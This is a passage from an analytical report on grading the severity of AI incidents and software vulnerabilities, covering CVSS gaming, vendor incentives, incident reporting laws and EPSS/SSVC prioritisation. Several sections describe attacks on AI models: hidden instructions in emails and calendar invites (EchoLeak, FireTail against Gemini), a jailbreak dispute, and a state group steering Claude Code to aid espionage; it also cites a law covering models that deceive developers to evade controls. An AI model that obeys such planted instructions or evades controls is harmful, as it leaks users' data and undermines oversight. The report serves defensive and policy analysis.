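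MIT also ran each model three times per incident. Averaged over the five classifications, Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94%. Haiku 4.5, one of the best models on severity, was the least consistent, at 69%, but MIT gives no consistency figure for severity alone.

These results come from only two reviewers and ten incidents. For the EU level, changing the answer on one incident moves the match rate by ten percentage points. The 100 severity ratings are weaker evidence than 100 independent ratings would be, because there are ten for each incident and a reviewer who misreads one report may get several ratings wrong. Another pair of reviewers could easily produce a kappa well above or below 0.31.

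According to the tracker's website, its model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The pilot supports this for severity, but users may not realise how low the agreement between experts is.

### Reports too thin to grade

The reviewers had to rely on public reports, which often leave out facts needed to grade severity. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes facts that are unavailable from facts that nobody can recover. A company may know how many customers a system harmed and not publish the number. But if it didn't keep adequate logs, or someone destroyed them, even a law requiring full disclosure wouldn't reveal the number. It can also be impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

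Some harms have no clear beginning or end. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that helped it wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use. Families fell into debt and many children went into foster care, so it is also unclear when the harm stopped. Anyone who graded the incident at the first news report would have missed most of the harm.

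The grade also depends on what an editor counts as one incident. If a scam takes $200 from each of 5,000 people, a single record shows a loss of a million dollars, while separate records show 5,000 small losses. Atherton and McGregor allow a campaign and one of its constituent events to have separate records when both are useful. This makes sense for finding incidents, but anyone who adds up severity across the database would count some harm twice.

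Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to add later reports to an incident's existing record, including those that add victims or correct figures. A severity grade would need a date and regular revision, or it would still reflect only the first news story. The AIID also records allegations without ruling on them, so a label like Severe could make a disputed claim look settled.

Paeth and colleagues describe a partial remedy from another AIID taxonomy, which covers the causes of failures. Its annotators mark each entry as known or only potential, and keep the passage that supports it. Graders could do the same for severity. A grade of "known 2, possibly 4" is less convenient than a single number, but readers would see more easily than from a compromise grade of 3 that the report lacks detail.

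The database would be unrepresentative even with better records. Hoffmann warns that it depends on journalism and so overrepresents incidents that attract attention. The share of severe cases in it is therefore a poor estimate of the share among all AI incidents.

### Harms that stay at level 3

Gomez and colleagues found gaps in the scale itself when they tested whether a set of eight criteria would bring serious incidents to international attention. One criterion asks whether harm has reached level 4 (severe) on a five-point scale. Two of their cases seemed plainly serious but never got there in any single harm category:

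- Thousands of people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of people without their consent, including minors, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour.
- OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

Both cases scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no rule for adding up the scores. The main harms, such as distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, didn't fit the level descriptions. Gomez and colleagues conclude that any rule about when to escalate first needs agreed definitions of harm and measurable severity levels.

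Their own results illustrate the difficulty. They report that both cases passed the level 4 test when they assessed the many small harms together, but that neither reached level 4 against the scale's quantified descriptions. Presumably they judged the combined harm severe even though it didn't meet the written descriptions. That may well be right, but it is a holistic judgment, and another team could have decided differently. The researchers acknowledge that their method involves such judgment calls.

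MIT's new types for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation should help with cases like these. But its table still rates incidents one at a time, and MIT says it doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up over many events. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms as banks treat fraud, by measuring the usual level and raising an alarm when it increases abnormally. They also want severity to depend on who is affected, since the same image or conversation can do more harm to a child or to someone with psychosis.

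### One espionage campaign under three designs

One of the ten cases is a security incident with documented harm. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to speed up espionage against organisations in several countries. Anthropic said in November 2025 that the group had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them, and that Claude had helped to extract private data. It didn't name the victims. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, the case went straight to escalation without a severity grade first.

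The next table gives the lowest and highest answers for the weighted formula that seem reasonable from public information. The government's scores and weights aren't public, so this example uses invented answer scores from 0 to 100 and weights all eight categories equally.

| Category | What is known | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | No reported disruption | 0 | 0 |
| Information impact | Theft of private data, extent unknown | 40 | 80 |
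| Recoverability | Systems can be restored, but stolen data can't be recalled | 25 | 75 |
| Observed activity | Successful intrusions | 75 | 100 |
| Location | Not public | 30 | 90 |
| Actor | State-sponsored group | 100 | 100 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Victims not named | 20 | 80 |
| Potential impact | Victims not named | 20 | 80 |
| **Average** | | **39** | **76** |

The missing facts alone leave a range of 37 points. The three categories about harm done contribute only about a fifth of the total in the low case and a quarter in the high case, so the score depends mostly on who the attackers were and what they might have done. The weights also affect the score. If functional impact counted three times as much as each of the other categories, the range would fall to between 31 and 61.

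Under MIT's original harm table, most ratings are 1, since nobody has reported injuries, damaged equipment or biased treatment. Privacy could be rated from 2 to 4, depending on whose data the group took and how much. Financial loss might be rated from 1 to 3, because the victims had to investigate and repair their systems. The highest of the ten ratings is then between 2 and 4, but the average is between 1.1 and 1.5, so grading by the average would rate a foreign state's break-in at several organisations as close to negligible.

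The table also has no obvious place for the main harm of espionage. Stealing trade secrets or government documents isn't exactly a privacy violation, and the damage may not appear for years or may never be noticed. Hoffmann and Frase mention theft of intellectual property as an intangible harm, but it isn't one of the ten types. Raters would either leave it out or put it under financial loss or property, depending on how strictly they applied the table.

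The threshold classes provide only a tentative label for the campaign. It probably counts as an AI incident under the OECD's definition, since stealing private data is likely to breach laws that protect people's rights. Whether it is a serious incident depends on how severe the breach was. It doesn't count as a disaster, because no community struggled to cope with its effects.

Three of the four results in the EU definition seem not to apply, because there were no reports of deaths or injuries, irreversible disruption, or serious harm to property or the environment. The fourth concerns fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data. To decide whether it applies, a lawyer would have to know whether the stolen files held personal data covered by EU law, and whether a theft by outsiders infringes an obligation in the sense of the Act.

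An inventory of the stolen files would narrow the result under all three designs. If the files contained only a few engineers' passwords, which the victims changed the same day, the privacy rating would be about 2 and there would be little reason to call the incident serious. If they contained the medical records of a million people, the rating would be at least 4, and the rights question would be hard to avoid.

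## How severity grades are gamed

A list of the stolen files would determine much of an incident's severity grade, but the company best able to compile it is often the one a high grade would hurt. Similarly, a vendor usually knows the most about a vulnerability in its own product and has the most to lose from a high grade.

### Who wants which grade

Vendors usually prefer low grades, which worry fewer customers and bring less bad press. But they sometimes have reason to prefer a high grade, because it gets customers to install a fix. Microsoft graded EchoLeak, the leak in its own AI assistant, higher than NIST did. People who find flaws want high grades if their bounty depends on the grade. A company that must report serious incidents to a regulator would rather conclude that an incident wasn't serious.

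Firms that sell security products benefit from alarming grades, and a few benefit from doubts about the official ones. VulnCheck, for example, maintains a list of corrected CVSS scores for its users. In *Who to Trust?*, Baines argues on the company's behalf that the NVD's scores are often wrong. The argument may be right, but it also advertises VulnCheck.

### Four answers, each of them defensible

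To game a grade under a rubric, an interested party needs a question with two defensible answers. Grading the leaking email assistant under CVSS version 3.1 involves at least four such questions.

| Question | Vendor's answer and argument | Finder's answer and argument |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | High: the attack failed 14 times in 20 | Low: an attacker can send as many emails as it takes |
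| User interaction | Required: the user has to ask for a summary | None: asking for summaries is what the product is for |
| Scope | Unchanged: the same permissions cover the assistant and the files | Changed: the files belong to a separate service |
| Integrity | None: the attacker only reads files | Low: the attacker controls what the assistant does |
| **Score** | **5.3, Medium** | **9.3, Critical** |

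The finder and the vendor agree that the attack works over the network, needs no account and leaks a lot of information. Their scores are four points apart, though neither has lied. A single answer can change the band. With the finder's answers on complexity and interaction and the vendor's answers on the other two questions, the score is 7.5 (High). Switching either complexity or interaction to the vendor's answer makes it Medium.

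Vendors can also influence a grade through how they describe the settings an attack needs. CVSS tells raters to assume whatever configuration the attack requires, but a vendor's public description can make that configuration sound unusual, or mention a protection without saying how many customers turn it on. The description can also influence outside raters such as NVD analysts, who work only from public material. Zhang and colleagues heard in interviews that some vendors explain their scoring in the questions and answers attached to an advisory, and that NVD analysts then often reach the same vector. These vendors tend to explain only unexpected answers, such as High complexity, and not Low complexity. This is understandable, but it means outsiders see more of the arguments for a lower score.

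Claimed mitigations are even easier to game. In AIVSS, the scheme for AI agents, the rater declares how strong the defences are, and that answer alone can lower the assistant's score from 7.9 (High) to 5.3 (Medium). Outsiders can at least dispute attack complexity by referring to the published flaw, but they normally can't see the internal tests behind a vendor's claim that its prompt filter has been "validated".

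### Do vendors score their own products lower?

A little, it seems, but the evidence doesn't point clearly to self-interest. Zhang and colleagues ran a regression on the 26,931 vulnerabilities for which a CNA and the NVD had published different scores. It predicts the CNA's score minus the NVD's. Being a vendor adds 1.19 points, and the paper concludes that vendors score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD when the two disagree. However, the regression also has a constant of −1.48, the starting point to which the 1.19 must be added:

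−1.48 + 1.19 = −0.29

So when vendors and the NVD disagree, vendors score roughly 0.3 points lower, before a small adjustment for the length of the description. The 1.19 mostly reflects vendors scoring higher than other CNAs. By the same calculation, security researchers who issue CVEs score between 1.8 and 2.6 points below the NVD, depending on who published first. Researchers have no product to protect and might gain some fame from a high score, so self-interest can't be the main reason that CNAs score lower than the NVD. These figures are rough because some organisations belong to more than one category and the regression explains only about 12% of the variation.

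Bug bounty companies' grades are more suspicious. Their odds of disagreeing with the NVD were 5.3 times those of other CNAs on availability and 2.2 times on integrity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that finders may stress these impacts to earn a reward. But those figures count disagreements in either direction, and the bounty companies' overall scores were not significantly higher or lower than those of other CNAs.

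VulnCheck's count offers some evidence against deliberate downgrading. Baines looked at two kinds of web flaw that always need a victim to do something, so rating user interaction as None is a mistake. The primary source, nearly always NIST, made this mistake in 1.1% of cases, and the secondary sources, often vendors, made it in 15%. The mistake raises the score, so it made the flaws look more severe.

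Some disagreement would occur even if nobody had a stake in the score. In *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database*, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General (2026) had three of its own security specialists score vulnerabilities from public information, with two assigned to each. The two specialists produced the same vector for 8 of 69 vulnerabilities. According to the report, NIST officials defended independent scoring by saying that submitters may be biased, but supplied no evidence of bias.

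Zhang and colleagues list eight causes of disagreement, and self-interest isn't among them. That is only somewhat reassuring, because the list comes from asking the NVD, the CNAs and members of the group that maintains CVSS, and a vendor that skewed its scores in its own favor would be unlikely to say so.

### Forty GitHub records, answer by answer

NIST's audit of GitHub from July 2026 is small, but it gives a reason for every disagreement. The two agreed on 265 of 320 answers, or 83%. That sounds good until one calculates the scores. Running both sets of answers through the CVSS formula gives this:

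| NIST's score compared with GitHub's | Records | Of these, in a different band |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 28 | 17 |
| The same | 3 | 0 |
| Lower | 9 | 4 |

NIST's scores are 0.9 points higher on average, and more than half of the 40 records change band. Two go from Medium to Critical.

Attack complexity accounts for much of the gap. GitHub rated it High in 19 records, and NIST changed 16 of them to Low, each time because its analyst had found no race condition, special secret or intercepted connection that the attack depended on. NIST never changed a Low to High. This pattern could mean that someone was using the complexity rating to lower scores, or that the people who wrote the records knew of real obstacles and didn't describe them. GitHub mostly issues records for open-source projects that other people maintain, so it has little to gain from lower scores, though the maintainers might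 benefit.

NIST assumes the worst when facts are missing, which would widen the gap even if every vendor were honest. In an earlier audit, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 04/25/2026* (2026), an analyst changed an attack vector from Local to Network because information was missing.

A better test would compare how a company scores flaws in its own products with how it scores similar flaws in other people's, or check whether a vendor's scores cluster at 6.9 and 8.9, just below the thresholds for High and Critical. Neither analysis seems to have been published.

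### How much checking is left

Since April 2026, most vendor scores have had no routine second opinion. Under NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, analysts assign a score if nobody else has. They may also add their own if they notice during other work that an existing score doesn't fit the CVSS guidelines or the public facts. Anyone can email NIST to request one, and NIST promises to review such requests. NIST doesn't appear to have changed this policy since April 2026.

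In *Two Months In*, Bos (2026) reports that NIST analysed 6,759 of the 13,441 new CVEs in the first two months and gave its own CVSS vector to 2,645, about 20% of the total. Many of those 2,645 presumably had no score from the CNA, so the share of vendor scores that NIST independently checked was probably smaller. (Bos's company sells vulnerability data to fill the gap.) Bos adds that FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, requires providers to use NIST's score, which now often doesn't exist.

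NIST could hardly return to scoring everything by hand. In May the inspector general expected the year's CVEs to pass 60,000, but *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they had passed 100,000 by 18 November. NIST has asked the public how to modernise the database with AI and automation, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

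NIST audits CNAs' scores, but a CNA can earn a high acceptance level by scoring carefully and keep it after it stops doing so. NIST's *Understanding Acceptance Levels* describes three levels, based on how often a CNA's answers match NIST's. At 95%, a CNA reaches the top level, where NIST treats the CNA's scores as equal to its own and reviews as few as one in ten. GitHub is on the middle level. But according to NIST's *Collaborative Vulnerability Metadata Acceptance Process (CVMAP)* (2022), the agency won't lower any CNA's level "until further notice", because it is behind with other work.

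### curl and the outside scorers

Outside scorers can be badly wrong too, as the maintainers of curl have complained for years. By March 2023 they had published 135 vulnerabilities, according to *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (2023). They don't use CVSS. According to heise online's *Vulnerability assessment*, they assign severity by judgment on their own four-level scale. But the CVE system expects a CVSS score, so somebody else supplies one. *CVSS is dead to us* objects to this and points out that people run curl in countless different environments, which makes a single worst case hard to define.

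That same month curl announced CVE-2023-27536 as Low, and the NVD scored it 9.8, Critical. The NVD cut the score to 7.5 after the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained, but he said the new score was still scaremongering. One way to get from 9.8 to 7.5 is to change integrity and availability from High to None, a large correction to make because of one complaint.

It happened again in December 2024. The curl project announced a flaw as Low, and a few days later security websites were reporting it as critical, as Stenberg (2024) describes in *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans*. CISA, which had taken over much of the NVD's scoring, had given it 9.1, according to Stenberg (2024), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*. CISA later lowered the score.

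Maintainers have an obvious interest in a lower grade. In this case, however, the researcher who had found the flaw also called the 9.1 wrong. That objection deserves extra weight because researchers normally gain from having a Critical rating on record. The appeal lowered the score, but by then the news stories had gone out, and automated tools that block software with critical flaws may already have acted on the 9.1.

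VulnCheck's leading example is another inflated NVD score, for a flaw in Webmin, a tool for managing servers. Baines argues that the score should fall from 9.8 to 7.2 because the attacker has to log in. The login requirement should lower the score, but 7.2 is disputable because it assumes the attacker needs High privileges. If an ordinary account is enough, the privileges answer is Low and the score is 8.8.

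### Changing the category instead of the grade

Parties who can't win an argument about a flaw's severity can sometimes avoid it by disputing the flaw's category instead. In 2020 the researcher Oskars Vegeris told Microsoft that a single chat message in Teams could run code on the recipient's computer without a click. Microsoft's bounty programme classed the report as "Important, Spoofing", which Vegeris said was one of the lowest ratings available. He objected publicly that spoofing, which means pretending to be someone else, was a poor description of running code on a colleague's machine. Microsoft fixed the flaw but issued no CVE, on the grounds that Teams updates itself, so there was no public score to dispute.

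In September 2025 the security company FireTail reported that it could hide instructions to Google's Gemini assistant in calendar invitations and emails, using characters that people can't see but the model reads. Google considered this social engineering, meaning an attack that works by tricking a person, so it declined to treat it as a security bug. FireTail disagreed and published its findings. It said that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot seemed to strip out the hidden characters.

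Google's position has some basis, since some of the demonstrations did need a user to act on a misleading summary. But if an assistant can search a mailbox by itself, hidden text in an email might lead to a theft without the user being tricked. Under CVSS, the dispute would have been about user interaction, which changes the score by about one point here. Because Google settled the question before any grading began, it determined whether the issue was graded at all. FireTail also sells AI security products, so it had a reason to want the attention.

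The CVE system can publicly record disagreements of this kind. If a vendor or other authority challenges whether a vulnerability is real, the record may carry a "disputed" tag, according to NIST, so readers see both the claim and the objection. When a company privately rejects a report, there is no public record of the disagreement unless the finder publishes the report.

### Pressure on an expert

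Holistic judgment has no rubric answers to change, so an interested party has to influence the expert, most simply by arguing. In June 2026, US officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Fable 5 was. Anthropic had a product off the market, which gave it a strong incentive to call the case borderline, though it may also have been correct.

Inside a company, the pressure can be less explicit. The expert who grades the email assistant probably works with the people who would have to cancel a launch to fix it. Even if nobody asks for a Medium, a product manager can question every High and never question a Medium, and after a year the expert may have learned to grade Medium to avoid the meetings.

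Finders can game a grade by choosing the most vivid demonstration. CVSS gives some protection because the rater has to consider what the flaw could expose, not what the finder chose to show. An experienced triager would probably consider this without CVSS, but would have to remember to do so each time.

A rubric doesn't remove any of this pressure, since somebody still picks the answers, but it does make the result easier to contest. NIST could object to GitHub's High on attack complexity in one line, and GitHub could reply with the missing condition. If GitHub had published only the word Medium, NIST could have said little more than that it disagreed. But a rubric also lets an interested party see exactly which answers to change, and by how much. A vendor with a 7.5 can try all eight questions in an online calculator and find the smallest change that lowers the grade to Medium. It can't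 do that with an expert, though it may well learn over time which arguments the expert likes.

Rubrics seem better suited to grading that others can see and challenge. If a company answers the questions in private and publishes only the severity band, it can tell which answers to shade to get the band it wants, and outsiders can't check them.

### Incidents that companies classify themselves

Reporting laws raise the stakes, because an event below the threshold may never reach the regulator at all. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

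- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under the first item, a developer would have no duty to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. The fourth item applies only if the developer judges that the model was deceiving it and not just wrong, that this happened outside a test designed to provoke deception, and that the increase in risk was material. A developer could decide in good faith that any one of these conditions was not met, which would be enough to exclude the event from the fourth item.

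The espionage campaign that used Claude Code is a useful test of the law's reporting requirement, although it took place before the law applied. The attackers stole their victims' data rather than Anthropic's model weights. Nobody reported an injury, the harm was far below the catastrophic thresholds, and the attackers deceived the model rather than the other way around. On a plain reading, the law would not require a report if the same thing happened in 2026. Anthropic published its account anyway, so we can't infer what a company will disclose from its legal duties alone.

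The EU has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Under its voluntary code of practice, an incident's category determines the reporting deadline, so a provider that wants more time has a reason to choose a category with a later deadline. Providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for several other serious harms.

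Outsiders don't seem able to tell how companies have used this freedom. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its first summary, with the companies' names removed, isn't due until 2027. Even a full list of reports wouldn't help much, because it would leave out events that companies had misclassified as not reportable. The law protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and they may be the only people who could notice a misclassification.

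### Which remedies would help

Outside scorers are the obvious remedy for vendors' self-interest. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General estimated that NIST would free about $800,000 over two years by minimizing its own scoring, which is a modest price for a second opinion on a large part of the world's software. But the curl disputes and the worst-case answers in NIST's audits suggest that outsiders without the vendor's information often remove the vendor's bias but introduce errors. Scoring a random sample would cost less than scoring everything, and vendors wouldn't know which of their grades the outsiders would check.

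Publishing the reasons for each answer addresses both problems. If a CNA had to write one sentence justifying each answer that lowers the score, GitHub's sixteen disputed answers would have either stated the condition that makes the attack hard or looked unsupported from the start. Vendors should have to explain Low complexity as well, or readers will see reasons only for the answers that lower the score. Under AIVSS, the most useful reason would be a link to the test that shows a defence works. Without that link, it would be reasonable to require the rater to use the value for no mitigation.

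Appeals correct some mistakes, but which ones depends on who appeals. Stenberg watches curl's scores closely and objects when they are too high. No one has the same motive to object when a little-known product gets a Medium that should be a High. If only vendors appeal, and some of their appeals succeed, grades will drift downwards even if every decision is reasonable. NIST's policy of accepting requests from any user helps, provided users know about it and NIST has time to answer. In bounty programmes, the finder is the one who complains, so grades tend to drift upwards instead. A programme could have a second person grade disputed reports without seeing the first grade or the sum at stake.

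Auditing past grades is the most promising remedy for gaming under holistic judgment, because there is little else to check. A company could regrade a random tenth of last year's cases, with the product names and original grades hidden, to see whether it had graded flaws in its own flagship product more leniently. The results have to have consequences, which NIST's audits currently lack.

For incident reporting, the sample should come from the events that companies decided not to report. A regulator could require companies to log each of these events, with a sentence on which condition for reporting they thought it failed to meet, and could read a few dozen entries a year. Companies would still make the first decision about whether to report.

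## From severity grade to order of repair

When a vendor gets a flaw's grade lowered from High to Medium, customers often take longer to repair it. Teams usually turn grades into a queue in one of two ways. Some set a deadline for each severity band, such as a week for Critical and a month for High, so their workload depends on how many flaws get each label. Others sort the flaws by score and work down the list until they run out of time. Either way, a queue based on severity alone doesn't account for how likely an attack is.

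### Coverage and efficiency

Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of exploited flaws that a team treated. Efficiency, which they call precision, is the share of treated flaws that attackers exploited. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 flaws, and attackers will go on to exploit 40 of them.

| Rule | Flaws treated | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
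| Treat everything | 1,000 | 40 | 100% | 4% |
| Treat every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more | 500 | 30 | 75% | 6% |
| Treat the 50 flaws that seem likeliest to be attacked | 50 | 16 | 40% | 32% |
| Treat 50 flaws at random | 50 | 2 | 5% | 4% |

Repairing the 50 flaws most likely to be exploited is far more efficient than using the CVSS threshold, but it leaves 24 exploited flaws open instead of 10. The CVSS rule requires 450 more repairs to fix 14 more exploited flaws, or about 32 repairs each. That may be worthwhile if repairs are cheap and a break-in would be ruinous.

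The two measures are linked:

efficiency = coverage × share of all flaws exploited ÷ share of all flaws treated

If attackers exploit 4% of flaws and a team treats half of all flaws, its efficiency can't exceed 8%, whatever rule it uses to choose them. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, 50.7% of about 239,000 scored CVEs had a CVSS score of 7 or higher, and attackers exploit around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month. Even if every exploited flaw scored 7 or higher, treating all flaws with such scores would have an efficiency of at most about 10% over a month.

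Both measures count all flaws equally, regardless of how much damage they cause. A flaw that exposes one shopping list counts as much as one that shuts down a hospital, so a team could do well on both measures and still miss the most damaging flaw.

### EPSS: estimating the chance of an attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. It works in three steps:

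1. It collects data on each published CVE, including the vendor, the flaw's age, words in the description, the CVSS answers, mentions online and any public exploit code. The SANS Internet Storm Center puts the number of signals at about 1,400.
2. A machine-learning model looks for patterns that distinguished exploited flaws from the rest in the past.
3. The model gives every CVE a probability from 0 to 1, and recalculates it daily.

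EPSS also gives a percentile, the share of other CVEs with a lower probability. On 16 November 2026, EchoLeak, the data leak in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, had a probability of 7.2% but was in the 94th percentile, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), because most flaws are much less likely to be exploited.

That 7% also calls for caution. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers when it published the CVE, so no customer should still have a vulnerable copy. The estimate probably reflects how much attention EchoLeak received. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) converts 30-day estimates to yearly ones by assuming that the probability stays constant, which the paper calls naive. For EchoLeak this gives a yearly estimate of 1 − (1 − 0.0717)^(365/30), or about 60%, for a flaw that probably nobody can exploit any more.

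On average, EPSS does much better than guessing. In a test reported in Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on the same data. Random guesses would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1.0. Empirical Security helped create EPSS and sells support for it, so an outside test of version 5 would be useful.

### SSVC: from four answers to an action

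Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the decision tree that outputs an action instead of a score, comes from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and CISA (2022) published a version for US government bodies and critical infrastructure. An analyst answers four questions in order:

- **Exploitation:** is there no evidence of attacks, a public proof of concept, or active exploitation?
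- **Automatable:** could an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain partial or total control of the software, or partial or total access to its information?
- **Mission and well-being impact:** how much do essential functions depend on the software, and how badly could people be hurt? The answer is low, medium or high.

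The answers lead to one of four actions. Track means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track\* means the same with closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and repairing the flaw sooner than normal. Act means involving leadership and repairing it as soon as possible.

Three days after EchoLeak became public, CISA recorded its answers to the first three questions as none, yes and total. It left out mission impact, which depends on the organisation. The top row of this table therefore gives EchoLeak's result, and the other rows show what the result would have been with more evidence of exploitation.

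| Exploitation | Low mission impact | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CISA's answer) | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Track | Track\* | Attend |
| Active | Attend | Act | Act |

So a flaw that Microsoft scored as Critical could wait for the normal update schedule in most organisations. Only an organisation with high mission impact, such as an agency that couldn't do its essential work without Copilot, would have to fix it sooner.

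Two of CISA's answers are debatable, but changing either one has little effect on the repair timing. EchoLeak exposed what one user's assistant could reach, which arguably isn't "total disclosure of all information on the system". Changing that answer from total to partial gives the same three results. An analyst could also call prompt injection a well-known method of attack, which counts as a public proof of concept. That would change only the medium result, from Track to Track\*, and both have the same repair schedule. Under CVSS, by contrast, a disagreement between Microsoft and NIST over two answers moved EchoLeak from Critical to High.

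CISA's guide also handles unreliable attacks better than CVSS version 3.1 does. Under the guide, a small chance of total control counts as partial technical impact only if the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. An attacker can keep sending emails to the leaking email assistant, so failed attempts wouldn't lower the technical impact.

CISA's newer rules for federal agencies, from June 2026, produce quite different results. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the outcome for each of the 16 combinations of the rules' four factors (KEV listing, public exposure, automation and technical impact). With CISA's recorded answers, a flaw like EchoLeak needs repair within 3 days on an exposed system but within 60 days otherwise. It is hard to say which deadline applies to an AI assistant, because outsiders can't log in to it but can reach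 it with an email.

Customers can't install fixes for a hosted product like Copilot. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA adds them to KEV. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines.

### Four systems, 600 flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the ACM CCS security conference, compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft announced in its monthly updates from April to July 2024. The researchers used Microsoft's own CVSS scores and the EPSS estimates for 9 July 2024, which existed for only 458 of the vulnerabilities. A team with two years of scoring experience applied SSVC once for each level of mission impact.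 The Exploitability Index combines a neural network's analysis of the vulnerability's description with how often attackers have exploited the product before.

Agreement between the systems was no better than chance, with kappas from −0.01 to 0.03. To see how much work each system would create, the researchers counted the flaws in its top three non-empty bins. They divided each numerical scale into ten equal bins and used SSVC's four actions as its bins. They also looked at the 13 flaws listed in KEV.

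| System | Flaws in top three bins | Ratings of the 13 exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Over half | 12 at 7.0 or higher, 1 between 5 and 6 |
| Exploitability Index | Over half | 6 at 7.0 or higher, 7 between 4 and 7 |
| SSVC, low mission impact | Over half | 8 Attend, 5 Track |
| SSVC, medium | 37 | 8 Act, 5 Attend |
| SSVC, high | Over half | 13 Act |
| EPSS | 4 | 1 between 70% and 80%, 9 below 10%, 3 without an estimate |

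A team that fixed every flaw in the top three CVSS bins would have covered 92% of the exploited flaws, but with an efficiency below 4%, meaning that fewer than 4% of the flaws it fixed were exploited. Fixing those in the top three EPSS bins would have given 8% coverage and 25% efficiency, though the efficiency figure is based on four flaws, one of which was exploited.

SSVC's results are weak evidence of its ability to predict attacks. The researchers answered "active" for any flaw in KEV, so the tree's inputs already contained the information they were testing it on. At medium mission impact, Act and Attend together held exactly the 13 KEV flaws. At low mission impact, CISA's tree can lead only to Track or Attend, so the top three bins had to include all 600 flaws.

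The systems also ranked different flaws at the top. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems, even though ties made some of these lists much longer than 100. Under CVSS, 198 flaws shared the top 20 places. Four unrelated lists of those lengths would share about three flaws by chance, only slightly fewer than the five observed.

Koscinski and colleagues then checked all 1,226 flaws in KEV, using one EPSS estimate a month from before each flaw entered the catalogue. Only 19.9% of the flaws ever had an estimate of 50% or higher, and 8.3% reached 90%. Another 22.4% had no estimate before entry, and excluding them raises the share that reached 50% to about 26%. The researchers conclude that EPSS "underperforms as a predictive tool for real-world exploitation".

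This finding does not by itself show that EPSS's estimates are wrong, because most exploited flaws can have low estimates even if every estimate is right. Suppose EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a 2% chance of exploitation and 10 flaws an 80% chance, and attackers exploit exactly those proportions. They exploit 20 of the first group and 8 of the second, so only 8 of the 28 exploited flaws (29%) had an estimate above 50%. KEV is also a narrow test, with 1,226 entries in total, while EPSS's makers count about 12,000 exploited flaws every month. Still, a team that waited for a 50% estimate before repairing anything would have been too late for most of the flaws in KEV.

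### Why different answers can both be right

CVSS, EPSS and SSVC can rate the same flaw differently without any of them being wrong, because they assess different things. CVSS measures how bad an attack could be, EPSS estimates how likely one is, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do. A flaw that would expose every file but that attackers ignore should get a high CVSS score and a low EPSS estimate. A team has reason to use both systems because their results can differ in this way.

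Koscinski and colleagues recognise that each system has a different aim, but sometimes judge the systems as if they had the same one. They argue that CVSS should have scored all 13 exploited flaws above 9 because attackers were using them, although an attack makes a flaw more urgent to repair without making it more severe.

Their kappas also exaggerate the disagreement. EPSS gives most flaws less than a 10% chance of being exploited, so nearly all of them fall in its lowest bin, while most CVSS scores fall in the upper bins. When one rater gives every case the same label, kappa is 0 whatever the other rater does. Two systems could therefore rank 600 flaws in the same order and still have a kappa near 0. Measures of rank order showed some agreement between CVSS and EPSS, but it was modest at best.

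The low agreement between EPSS and the Exploitability Index is more worrying. Both are meant to show how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, yet their kappa was 0.00 and their rankings agreed only weakly. At least one of them must be a poor guide for these flaws.

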